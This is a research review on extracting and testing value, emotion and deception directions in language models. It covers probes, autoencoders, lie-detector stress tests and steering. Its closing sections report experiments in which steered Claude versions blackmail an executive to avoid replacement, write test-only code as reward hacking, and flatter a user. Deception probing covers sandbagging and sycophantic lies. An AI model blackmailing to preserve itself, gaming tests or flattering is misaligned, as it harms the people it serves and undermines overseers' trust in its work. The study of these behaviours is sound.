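When a language model writes the examples, its way of portraying a concept such as honesty becomes part of the vector. Vectors built from stories by the two writers, a large Qwen model and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, have a median cosine similarity of 0.87, which corresponds to an angle of about 30 degrees. Vectors built from random halves of the collection have a similarity of 0.99, so chance doesn't explain the difference between writers.

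Comparing the two writers reveals only their differences, but both followed the same instructions, saw the same two sample stories and worked from descriptions that the team had drafted with the help of language models. If both writers make honest characters calm and articulate, the honesty vector will also represent calmness and eloquence, and none of the transfer tests within the collection would detect the problem.

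Some words also appear mostly in the stories from one side. "Sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of those about hiding one. A classifier that only counts words and word pairs separates the two sides with a median score of 0.986, nearly as well as the activation vectors do. The team therefore took ten pairs of story sets, replaced the 30 most typical words of each side with fillers such as "thing" and "place", and rebuilt the vectors. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 to the originals, so their directions mostly don't depend on the replaced words. The other two were universalism, at 0.91, and "utilitarian push", at 0.78. Both are closer to what a value researcher would study than most of the eight, which include legalism and checking the units in a calculation.

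Vectors built from opposites partly capture a general difference between good and bad, because many pairs contrast something admirable with something objectionable. The largest component shared by the 1,036 vectors runs from good to bad and accounts for 23–25% of their total squared length. In Llama, the vector for "earning trust" versus "breaking trust" has a cosine similarity of 0.90 to this component. The average of all the vectors also has a similarity of about 0.3 to a direction that separates five-star from one-star Amazon reviews. A compassion vector thus contains some general approval, and the vectors for "warmth versus coldness" and "care versus harm" have a similarity of 0.85 in Qwen. Leshinskaya and Chakroff's *Value as Semantic Embedding* reports a related confusion between moral and pleasant things in an OpenAI model's embeddings.

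Researchers can limit these effects by having several unrelated models write the stories and by adding texts that people wrote for other purposes. They can also contrast the value with something else that people admire, such as honesty with tactful silence. General approval should then mostly cancel out.

### Word lists and trained probes

The simplest alternative uses a list of words for each side instead of stories, averages each list's embeddings and subtracts one average from the other. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, built directions from antonym pairs such as kind–cruel and found that the projections of other words onto them correlate highly with human ratings. However, the projections reduce to about three dimensions, so directions with very different names partly measure the same thing.

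Word lists are easy to inspect, and people have already rated many of the words. But if each word has one fixed vector, "honest" contributes the same amount to "she was honest" and "she was never honest". The scoring rule also matters. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) subtracts averaged "vice" words from averaged "virtue" words for each moral foundation, then scores a text by the squared distance between its words' cosine similarities with the resulting vector and a baseline. Squaring removes the sign, so the score measures how much a text has to do with care, and a text full of cruelty can score as high as one full of kindness.

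The weights of a trained probe also give a direction. Probes can use graded labels as well as two opposed groups. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) used regression on questionnaire items to fit directions for the Big Five personality traits. These directions also cleanly separated adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait. According to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), earlier research on the Big Five found that linear directions work well for detecting traits but less well for steering.

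One possible reason is that training rewards a probe for using any difference that separates the examples. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) warns that probes may exploit shortcuts that work on the training set and miss the more general structure. Suppose honest and deceptive texts differ by 2 on average in one coordinate, with a standard deviation of 2. They also differ by 0.5 in a second coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.1, because the deceptive texts happen to contain more quotation marks. Difference in means gives (2, 0.5), which is mostly the first coordinate. If the scatter is bell-shaped and independent in each coordinate, the best linear classifier divides each difference by its variance, which gives (0.5, 50), so it relies almost entirely on the quotation marks.

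The probe may well be the better choice for detecting a value in texts similar to the training examples. Difference in means is safer when the vector has to work on other kinds of text or steer the model, although in this example its vector, like the probe's, partly encodes punctuation.

### Principal components and the early "moral direction"

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. It needs no labels, which made it attractive in early research on values. But the sign of the direction is arbitrary, so a researcher still has to determine which end represents, for example, honesty. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) does this by majority vote over labelled examples, and notes that difference in means doesn't have this problem and often recovers directions better. *Dialz* (2025), a software toolkit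 for steering, offers both methods, so a researcher can compare them on the same texts.

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) found what they called a "moral direction" in the language model BERT. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?", computed an embedding for each verb and took the first principal component as the direction. It explained about 26% of the variance. They then scored other actions along it, and the scores had a correlation of 0.78 with yes-or-no answers from 29 students and 0.79 with answers from 234 people online.

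| Action | BERT | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The direction separated killing people from killing time, which a score based on the verb alone could not do. But helping old people scored barely positive, and eating meat scored almost as low as eating humans (−0.7). When the team repeated the analysis with random verbs, the correlation with human judgements was moderate at best and sometimes absent. Most of the moral content therefore came from choosing verbs that people already regard as clearly good, neutral or bad.

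*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a stronger model and a harder test. The test consists of pairs of short scenarios that US-oriented crowdworkers ranked by pleasantness. In an example from *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023), the bristles of a new toothbrush either feel soft or hurt the speaker's gums. The team embedded the training scenarios with text-embedding-ada-002, which OpenAI released in 2022, and took the first principal component. They used the crowdworkers' labels only to decide which end of it was pleasant and where to set the threshold.

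This single direction ranked 73.9% of new pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and 74.6% for a version of BERT trained on the whole labelled dataset. A classifier trained on 300 components reached 81.8%. It was striking at the time that an embedding model's most prominent direction was a usable scale of pleasantness, even though the model had no training on the task.

The result is weaker evidence about human values. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset supplied some of the supervision, because its makers designed the scenarios to isolate pleasure and pain. In a set of texts that differ mainly in pleasantness, the direction of greatest variation is likely to be pleasantness, just as carefully chosen verbs produced a moral direction in BERT. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* rightly objected that momentary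 pleasure is an extremely simplified model of what people value, so the result supports a direction for only one narrow reading of wellbeing.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find directions without anyone defining them in advance. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for value directions in existing autoencoders for two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama 3 8B. They took the 25 dictionary entries that responded most strongly to the words "your values" in a prompt, amplified each one a hundredfold and had the model answer a questionnaire on 17 values. Amplifying one of these entries changed a model's answer about perfectionism from a description of its importance for personal growth to a warning about "unrealistic expectations and disappointment".

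A single entry changed about four of the 17 values on average. Giving the model a fictional role, such as a named energy manager with a personality type, changed about 15 in Gemma and eight in Llama. Kang and colleagues take the smaller number of changes as a sign of precision, but it may partly reflect a weaker intervention, and an entry that shifts four values at once is not a vector for one of them. The team also learned what each entry did only by testing it, so a researcher who wants a fairness vector can't count on finding one.

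A sparse autoencoder's dictionary may not contain a direction for the value at all. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%. All four still reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variance. They found almost only the most frequent directions, so they could miss less common concepts such as humility or filial duty.

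Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real models with some of the autoencoders' parts kept at or near random values. These scored almost as well as normal ones on standard tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the entries are, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge. High scores on these tests therefore don't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. Four of the six researchers also worked on *From Stories to Features*, which presents its vectors as an alternative to autoencoders, but other groups have reported similar problems, for example in *AxBench: Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*.

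Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute part of that verdict, arguing that *AxBench* used poorly labelled entries and the same steering strength for all of them. They matched entries to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the strength for each. Steering then worked nearly as well as LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute, but less well than asking for the concept in the prompt.

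This makes the autoencoder useful for steering again, but it removes much of the method's original advantage because selecting features requires labelled texts, as difference in means does. The tags are also mostly topics, such as baseball, which are easier to label than fairness. A researcher who has already defined a value and collected examples of it can compute the difference in means without an autoencoder.

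## Checking that the vector tracks the value and not something else

A value vector can perfectly separate the examples used to build it and still fail to detect the value in new settings, or respond to something else, such as politeness. The second failure often causes the first. For example, if an honesty vector mostly measures politeness, it will stop working when honest people are rude.

Suppose 95% of the honest speakers in a collection are polite and 95% of the deceptive ones are rude. A probe that detects only politeness will then be 95% accurate, even on new texts from the same collection, so a researcher who tests only on that collection won't see that the probe doesn't track honesty. Its accuracy drops to 50% on texts where politeness is unrelated to honesty, and it could drop to 5% where most honest speakers are rude and most deceptive ones are polite.

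### What control tasks add

A probe can also score well by memorising. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. No rule of grammar predicts the random labels, so a probe can learn them only word by word. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

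| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network is slightly more accurate on the real labels, but it does almost as well on meaningless ones, so its accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was a little more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

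A weakness of control tasks, according to *Probing via Prompting* (2022), is that the activations may still contain the information needed to predict the random labels. An activation that identifies a word also identifies whatever label the researcher attached to that word. A high control score may therefore reflect information in the model's activations as well as the probe's ability to memorize labels.

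Values need a different control, because each text usually occurs only once. If every text has its own random label, no probe can beat 50% on new texts, so the comparison is useless. The random labels must be assigned to something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes on a model's step-by-step reasoning, where a probe might be relying on an activation's position in the chain. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position.

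An honesty probe might use topic as a shortcut. To see how easily it picks up topics, the researcher could give all courtroom texts one random label and all texts about family quarrels another. The researcher could then shuffle the "honest" and "deceptive" labels within each topic to measure the accuracy that topic alone can produce. If the probe does no better with the real labels, its accuracy is not evidence that it tracks honesty.

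A highly selective probe can still track something other than the intended value, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. A probe meant to detect honesty that instead detects politeness would count as highly selective because it would do badly on random labels. Revealing the error requires testing the probe on texts that are polite but dishonest, or honest but impolite.

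### From abstract descriptions to stories

*BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe trained on abstract descriptions of a value can detect that value in concrete events. It covered ten values (patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest) and six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families.

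For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences that used the value's name and 400 unrelated ones, such as one about a breeze in a park. A language model then explained each sentence in up to 80 words. GPT-4o scored each word in the explanations from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind. In one explanation, "patriotism" got 6, "nation" 4 and "loyalty" 3. The team trained linear probes to predict these scores from the activations at each layer and kept the best layer, usually one near the middle.

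They applied the probes to three kinds of text:

- explanations that they had kept out of training
- accounts of events, written by GPT-4o or taken from Wikipedia, CNN and the question-and-answer site Quora
- the models' own reasoning about situations that call for a decision

One story conveys curiosity without using the word, by describing children who find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. In Qwen3-8B, the probe matching the value in the text had the highest average score for each of the ten values, on all three kinds of text. The other models showed the same pattern. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rated the stories, and their ratings agreed well with the probes' scores. This was a useful check because GPT-4o had supplied much of the data.

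The margins are modest, though. On average, the highest-scoring wrong probe reached 68–80% of the right probe's score. On Qwen3-8B's explanations of equality, the equality probe averaged 0.34 and the cooperation probe 0.32. The cooperation probe also scored 0.28 on explanations of individualism, close to the individualism probe's 0.33, although cooperation and individualism often conflict. The probes probably respond in part to talk about values in general. Zhang and colleagues contrasted each value with unrelated text instead of with an opposing value, so the training did not discourage this. They also trained the probes to detect whether a text is relevant to a value, so a story about a coward might score as high for courage as one about a hero.

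The probes worked on stories, which are a better test than decisions of whether a probe works beyond abstract talk. To obtain the reasoning for decisions, the team asked each model to analyse the situation "only from the perspective of human-value", which encourages it to use the vocabulary of the training texts. In Qwen3-8B, the patriotism probe averaged 0.36 on explanations of patriotism, 0.25 on stories and 0.33 on this reasoning.

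### Why steering left the abstract judgements unchanged

The team also steered the models along the probes' directions while asking them whether an explanation or a story was relevant to a value, and which of two actions they would choose, such as a treasure hunt or a piano lesson. Adding the direction made the models more likely to call a story relevant and to choose the action that fitted the value. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. But for explanations, the average probability of "relevant" stayed near 50% at every steering strength.

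Zhang and colleagues suggest either that abstract values act as "stable representational anchors" that steering can't easily move, or that the explanations lie in "safe regions" of activation space where a shift has no visible effect.

The choice of texts alone may explain the difference. The team removed stories and decisions on which the model was already nearly certain, but did not filter the explanations this way. Half of the explanations came from sentences that named the value and half from unrelated sentences, so the model was sure that some were relevant and others were not, even though the average was 50%.

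Suppose steering adds 1 to the log-odds of "relevant" for every text. (The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)).)

| Text | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided story | 50% | 73% |
| Explanation that names the value | 99% | 99.6% |
| Unrelated explanation | 1% | 2.7% |
| Average of the two explanations | 50% | 51% |

The same steering shifts the story by 23 percentage points and the average explanation by one point. Zhang and colleagues note that steering mainly shifts the intermediate cases. The abstract question may also be too easy, since a model can connect an explanation of patriotism with patriotism just by matching the word.

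A fairer comparison would use abstract statements that the model is undecided about, such as "paying taxes cheerfully is a form of patriotism", and would report changes in log-odds. The experiment supports the claim that the directions affect judgements about events and choices, but it gives little reason to think that abstract concepts are harder to steer.

### A grammar vector that tracks morality

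*BACH-V* compares values that overlap even for people, so it's hard to say how much overlap between probes is too much. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) avoids this problem by choosing three kinds of good that people easily tell apart: morally good actions, grammatically good sentences and expensive objects.

They chose 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medicine, and described each at four levels of grammatical error, for a total of 68 sentences. A second set of 68 sentences places the same actions near objects at four price levels. For example, the kidney donor notices a $25 Casio on the nurse's wrist in one sentence and a $7,500 Omega in another. Separate groups of people rated the first set for morality and for grammar, with 41 ratings per sentence on each scale. The correlation between the two ratings was only 0.05. People rated the most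 garbled version of the kidney sentence −7.0 for grammar and 8.7 for morality, on scales from −10 to 10.

Many models separated morality from other qualities less well. Qwen2.5 7B's morality and grammar ratings had a correlation of 0.46. It gave a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 for grammar, while one about spending retirement savings on clean water got 9.29. The table shows how closely several models' grammar and price ratings followed morality and what they were supposed to measure.

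| Model | Grammar ratings with morality | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Price ratings with morality | Price ratings with actual prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
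| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 kept moral, grammatical and economic good apart about as well as people do. The number of parameters had almost no correlation with how much a model confused the three, so size alone doesn't explain this. The confusion was mostly moral value affecting the ratings of grammar and price. Bad grammar and expensive watches had little effect on moral ratings, which correlated with people's at 0.91 or higher in every chat model. The price results are harder to interpret than the grammar results, since a model might have rated the economic worth of the action instead of that of the object beside it.

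Cho and colleagues then built difference-in-means vectors for the three kinds of good in several open models. These vectors passed the usual checks. In Qwen2.5 7B, the price vector's scores for new objects correlated at 0.77 with their actual prices, and the morality vector's scores followed human ratings of 464 moral scenarios. None of the vectors responded to the size of animals, the temperature of US states or the wetness of weather.

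Yet when the team projected the 68 moral–grammatical sentences onto the morality and grammar vectors at layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.75. The grammar vector responded to morality as well as grammar. Animal sizes were too easy a test, because few people would have expected a grammar vector to track them. The controls have to include whatever the vector is most likely to track besides its target.

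The correlation between the morality and price scores also depends on the layer. In the same model, it was 0.37 at layer 9 and −0.80 at layer 17. A researcher who looked at only one of these layers could conclude that the model associates virtue with wealth or with poverty, depending on the layer. Base models showed the confusion too, so training models to be assistants can't be its only source.

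Two commercial embedding models did worse than any chat model in the table. The grammar vector for OpenAI's model had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings of morality and only 0.14 with human ratings of grammar. For Google's model, the figures were 0.59 and −0.09, so its grammar vector tracked morality instead. Cho and colleagues suspect that large chat models still conflate the two internally but correct this before they answer. That is possible, but results from embedding models can't show what happens inside a separate chat model.

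The team could reduce the confusion by changing the component along the morality direction. Removing that component with ordinary ablation had no reliable effect, so they subtracted it twice, which reverses it. In the toy space used earlier, this turns "good", (3, 4), into "bad", (4, 3). Doing this in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B improved its grammar ratings and raised the correlation between its price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, but did not change its ratings of animal size.

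This is good evidence that moral information was interfering with the other judgements. But the repair also made the model's moral ratings match people's less closely, with the correlation falling from 0.92 to 0.68. It is also unclear why reversing the component works when removing it doesn't. The model may store moral information in several places, and the reversed component could cancel what remains in the others.

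### From instructed to spontaneous deception

Researchers have tested generalisation most thoroughly for honesty vectors, because a reliable one could serve as a lie detector. The easiest way to collect lies is to instruct a model to deceive, but the worrying lies in ordinary use are those a model tells without being asked to.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the directions for these two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt contained a fact and a question about it. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive to deceive. The instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. The directions clearly overlap, but they are still about 60 degrees apart.

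The probes transferred better in one direction than in the other. The table gives the average of their accuracies on honest and deceptive answers.

| Trained on | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 100% | 89% |
| Spontaneous deception | 98% | 93% |

In the instructed examples, the label always matches the instruction in the prompt, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. Performance dropped much more when a probe also had to distinguish kinds of deception. After training on instructed examples, it recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

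Steering also worked across the two settings. Luikham subtracted the instructed direction in scenarios where the model had spontaneously fabricated an answer, and 97% of the answers became honest. Random directions of the same strength did this in 35% of cases, so part of the effect was not specific to the instructed direction. All of these results come from one model and from scenarios written by another model.

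Other tests found bigger drops. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured its AUC, the probability that a random deceptive answer scores higher than a random honest one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.87 and 0.71 in two tests about insider trading, and 0.61 for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Probes trained on those settings reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the model's activations contained the information, but training on role-play had produced the wrong direction.

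Yoo and Skapars then divided the role-play activations into principal components and had a language model judge which components described a general contrast. Retraining the probe on just 19 of these raised the lower insider trading score to 0.88, but the sandbagging score only to 0.66. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports a similar improvement from using the main directions along which a model's activations differ when it plays harmful and harmless characters.

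*Rift* (2026) provides the most optimistic evidence. It describes each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts, which makes different models comparable. Probes trained on one model family detected deception in another with an average AUC of 0.93, and they also worked across languages and with a different way of eliciting lies. Deception vectors are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one model, but the probes could still be tracking a shared confounder such as the order to deceive, which every model might represent in a similar way.

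### What lie detectors respond to

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such confounders in eight published probes. They built three sets of examples in which the truth goes against something that usually accompanies it:

- Probability. The prompt contains worked examples in which wrong answers earn points, so the model becomes more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.
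- A character's belief. The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 and may or may not say so.
- Obedience. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks this instruction and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

All eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. Some mostly measured whether an answer was likely or followed instructions. A simple linear probe passed all three tests after the team trained it on elementary facts together with answers that conflicted with instructions. Better training examples therefore solved a problem that a more complicated probe might not have solved.

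Von Klinski and colleagues had models play 15 characters who deny basic facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. At first, the false answers always came with a character's prompt and the true ones with the standard assistant's prompt, so a probe could separate them just by detecting which prompt was used. When the team put both answers under the character's prompt, many of the probes failed.

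Whether this counts as a failure depends on the definition of a lie. The team calls a statement a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its usual assistant, even when it fits the character. By that definition, an actor playing a flat-earther is lying when he says the earth is flat. Someone who wants to detect an intention to deceive may prefer a probe that doesn't activate in this case, and should say so before testing it.

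### Whether kinds of deception share one direction

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model the same factual sentences under an honest or a deceptive instruction, and varied the facts, the layer, the choice of tokens and the wording of the instructions. The wording explained 71% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the layer and the facts each explained less than 3%. The choice of contrast therefore matters far more than most technical settings.

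A standard deception probe had AUCs from 0.98 to 0.37 on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. At 0.37, it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than the deceptive ones. The probe flagged one truthful answer about the 737 MAX from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, and it also flagged harmless fiction. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that it may flag honesty when the role calls for a lie.

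They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffs, white lies and concealment. The standard probe had an average AUC of 0.69, the best single probe 0.72, and the best specialised probe for each dataset 0.80. The last figure overstates the specialised probes' performance, since the team chose the best ones after seeing the results. On new data made for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only eight. The kinds also overlap. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, tricks, white lies and false alarms gave very similar scores, whereas the probe for counterfeits gave different ones.

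*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that general and specific directions exist side by side. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as logical or ethical truth, worked well on the others. But their AUC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all of these together did well on each, so a failure to transfer doesn't prove that there is no common direction. However, that probe might still fail on a kind it wasn't trained on.

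Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred. A version weighted by the spread of the test data explained 98%:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two probes' directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts, so differences in dimensions where those texts hardly vary have little effect on it. Two honesty vectors can therefore have a low ordinary cosine similarity and still rank a given set of texts almost identically.

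Ying and colleagues also found that probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies better in the base model (0.74) than in the instruction-tuned one (0.62). A vector that works on one version of a model may need retesting on another.

### Checks to demand before believing a label

- **New settings.** Ask for the worst result on new kinds of text as well as the average. For honesty, some of the lies should be spontaneous.
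- **Reversed confounders.** The test should include texts in which the value and its usual companions come apart, such as rude honesty and polite deception.
- **Close relatives.** A fairness vector that ignores animal sizes may still respond to kindness, general approval or talk about values, so the researcher should measure those too.
- **Both ends of the scale.** Cruel texts should score low on a kindness vector.
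- **Simple baselines.** Compare the probe with one that uses only the words or the topic, and compare steering with random directions of the same strength.

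## Testing whether the vector changes what the model says and chooses

A vector can pass all of these checks without affecting the model's answers. Steering and ablation test whether the model uses what a probe can read. Suppose an activation has three dimensions, the third of which tracks honesty, and later layers use only the other two. A probe will read honesty perfectly in any kind of text, but changing the third number won't change any answers. Something similar happens in real models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that were present in the activations, but steering towards them worked only at late layers (22 in a Gemma model and 13 in OLMo).

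### Adding a direction and removing it

Steering replaces an activation h with

h + s·m·d,

where d is the direction scaled to length 1, m is the average length of an activation at that layer, and s is the strength. If d is at right angles to the activation, s = 0.05 turns the activation by about 3 degrees and s = 0.5 by about 27. Many researchers leave out m and multiply an unscaled vector by a number of their choice, so a strength of 2 in one study may be a weaker push than 0.5 in another.

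Ablation replaces h with

h − (h·d)d,

whose projection onto d is 0. Zero is not always a neutral value. If honest texts project to about 5 on an honesty direction and deceptive ones to about 3, ablation moves every text beyond the deceptive end. Setting each projection to the average, 4, removes the distinction without that side effect.

Steering shows whether a change along d is enough to shift the output, and ablation shows whether the output depends on the component along d. Both results also depend on the layer. At an early layer the model may not have computed the concept yet, and near the end little computation is left to use it. Researchers often choose layers between one-third and two-thirds of the way through the model, and Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, tested both ends of that range.

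The experiment tests different things depending on which tokens the vector is added to. Adding it to the tokens that describe an option can change how the model understands that option, while adding it to the tokens the model is writing can change its answer regardless of what it has read.

Finding the right steering strength usually takes some trial and error. Steering too strongly makes the output repetitive or incoherent, and sometimes the intended effect shrinks or reverses as the strength rises. Steering may also damage output on other topics, so *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* measures how much the same steering changes the model's output on 50 unrelated prompts. Even a vector that steers without these problems may be unsuitable for other purposes, because some methods that steer well don't preserve the relations between values.

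### 171 emotions in a commercial model

The most developed experiment of this kind on abstract concepts comes from Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues built vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Emotions are not values, but they are similarly abstract, and some of the words, such as "compassionate", "greedy" and "kind", are close to value words.

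For each word, Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in total, under orders never to use the word or a direct synonym. The team built the vectors by difference in means, with the average over all the emotions in place of an opposite. The resulting vectors sometimes responded to things that had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, the team collected activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the principal components p₁, p₂, … that explained half of the variance there, and removed them from each raw vector u:

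v = u − (u·p₁)p₁ − (u·p₂)p₂ − …

This is ablation applied to the vector itself. The main findings also held without it.

To check that the vectors tracked meaning and not vocabulary, the team wrote prompts in which only a number changed. In one, a user feels great after taking Tylenol for pain and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg or a life-threatening 8,000 mg. The user is cheerful in both versions, but in the later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, a difference that frightening words could not explain.

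The team then tested whether the vectors affect what Claude chooses. They wrote 64 activities, from pleasant to criminal, and had Claude pick one from each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (r = −0.74).

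To test causation, the team added one vector at a time, at strength 0.5, to the words describing half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had an even chance of being chosen would then be chosen about 77% or 15% of the time, respectively. Across 35 vectors, a vector's original correlation with preference predicted its effect when added (r = 0.85). This is much better evidence than one successful vector, because merely disturbing the model would not produce effects that followed the original correlations across all 35.

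The correlation may reflect a single scale from good to bad rather than 35 distinct emotions, since most of the vectors differ in how pleasant the emotion is, and pleasantness alone could produce it. The vector was also added to the description of the activity, so adding the "blissful" vector may work like writing "blissful" in front of that description. This would still be a causal effect, but on how the model reads the option.

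### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The good–bad explanation doesn't fully account for the results of other experiments. In one, Claude plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced by another system and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. The team used an earlier version of the model because the final one too often identified the scenario as a test. In another experiment, Claude has to write a function that adds up a list faster than is realistically possible. It can say that the requirement is unrealistic or write code that works only on lists like those in the tests, which counts as reward hacking. The table gives the rates at a strength of 0.05, a tenth of the strength used in the preference experiment.

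| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven programming tasks, reward hacking rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to 70% with strong steering towards it. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, though they should have had opposite effects if only the pleasantness of the emotion mattered.

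A similar test of a value vector could miss harmful effects, depending on what it measures. Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail only up to a strength of about 0.025. At 0.1, the assistant told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage, so a researcher who counted only blackmail would have recorded an improvement. When steering towards "desperate" led the model to cheat on the list task, its reasoning contained no visible sign of desperation. Many steering studies use a judge to rate how strongly a text expresses a concept, and that judge could miss such an effect.

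Steering also involved a trade-off, because adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic and subtracting it made Claude harsher. When a user believed that their paintings predicted the future, Claude without steering politely suggested coincidence and ways to test the idea. With the "loving" vector added at a strength of 0.1, Claude called the paintings a "profound gift".

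### What the study does not claim

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that internal representations of emotion concepts produce behaviour modelled on that of people under the influence of an emotion. They say this does not imply subjective experience. The same vectors are active for the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters, and they mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. The team also trained a classifier to find a lasting emotional state belonging to one speaker. It did well on data like its training data, but on ordinary documents the passages that activated it most had little emotional content.

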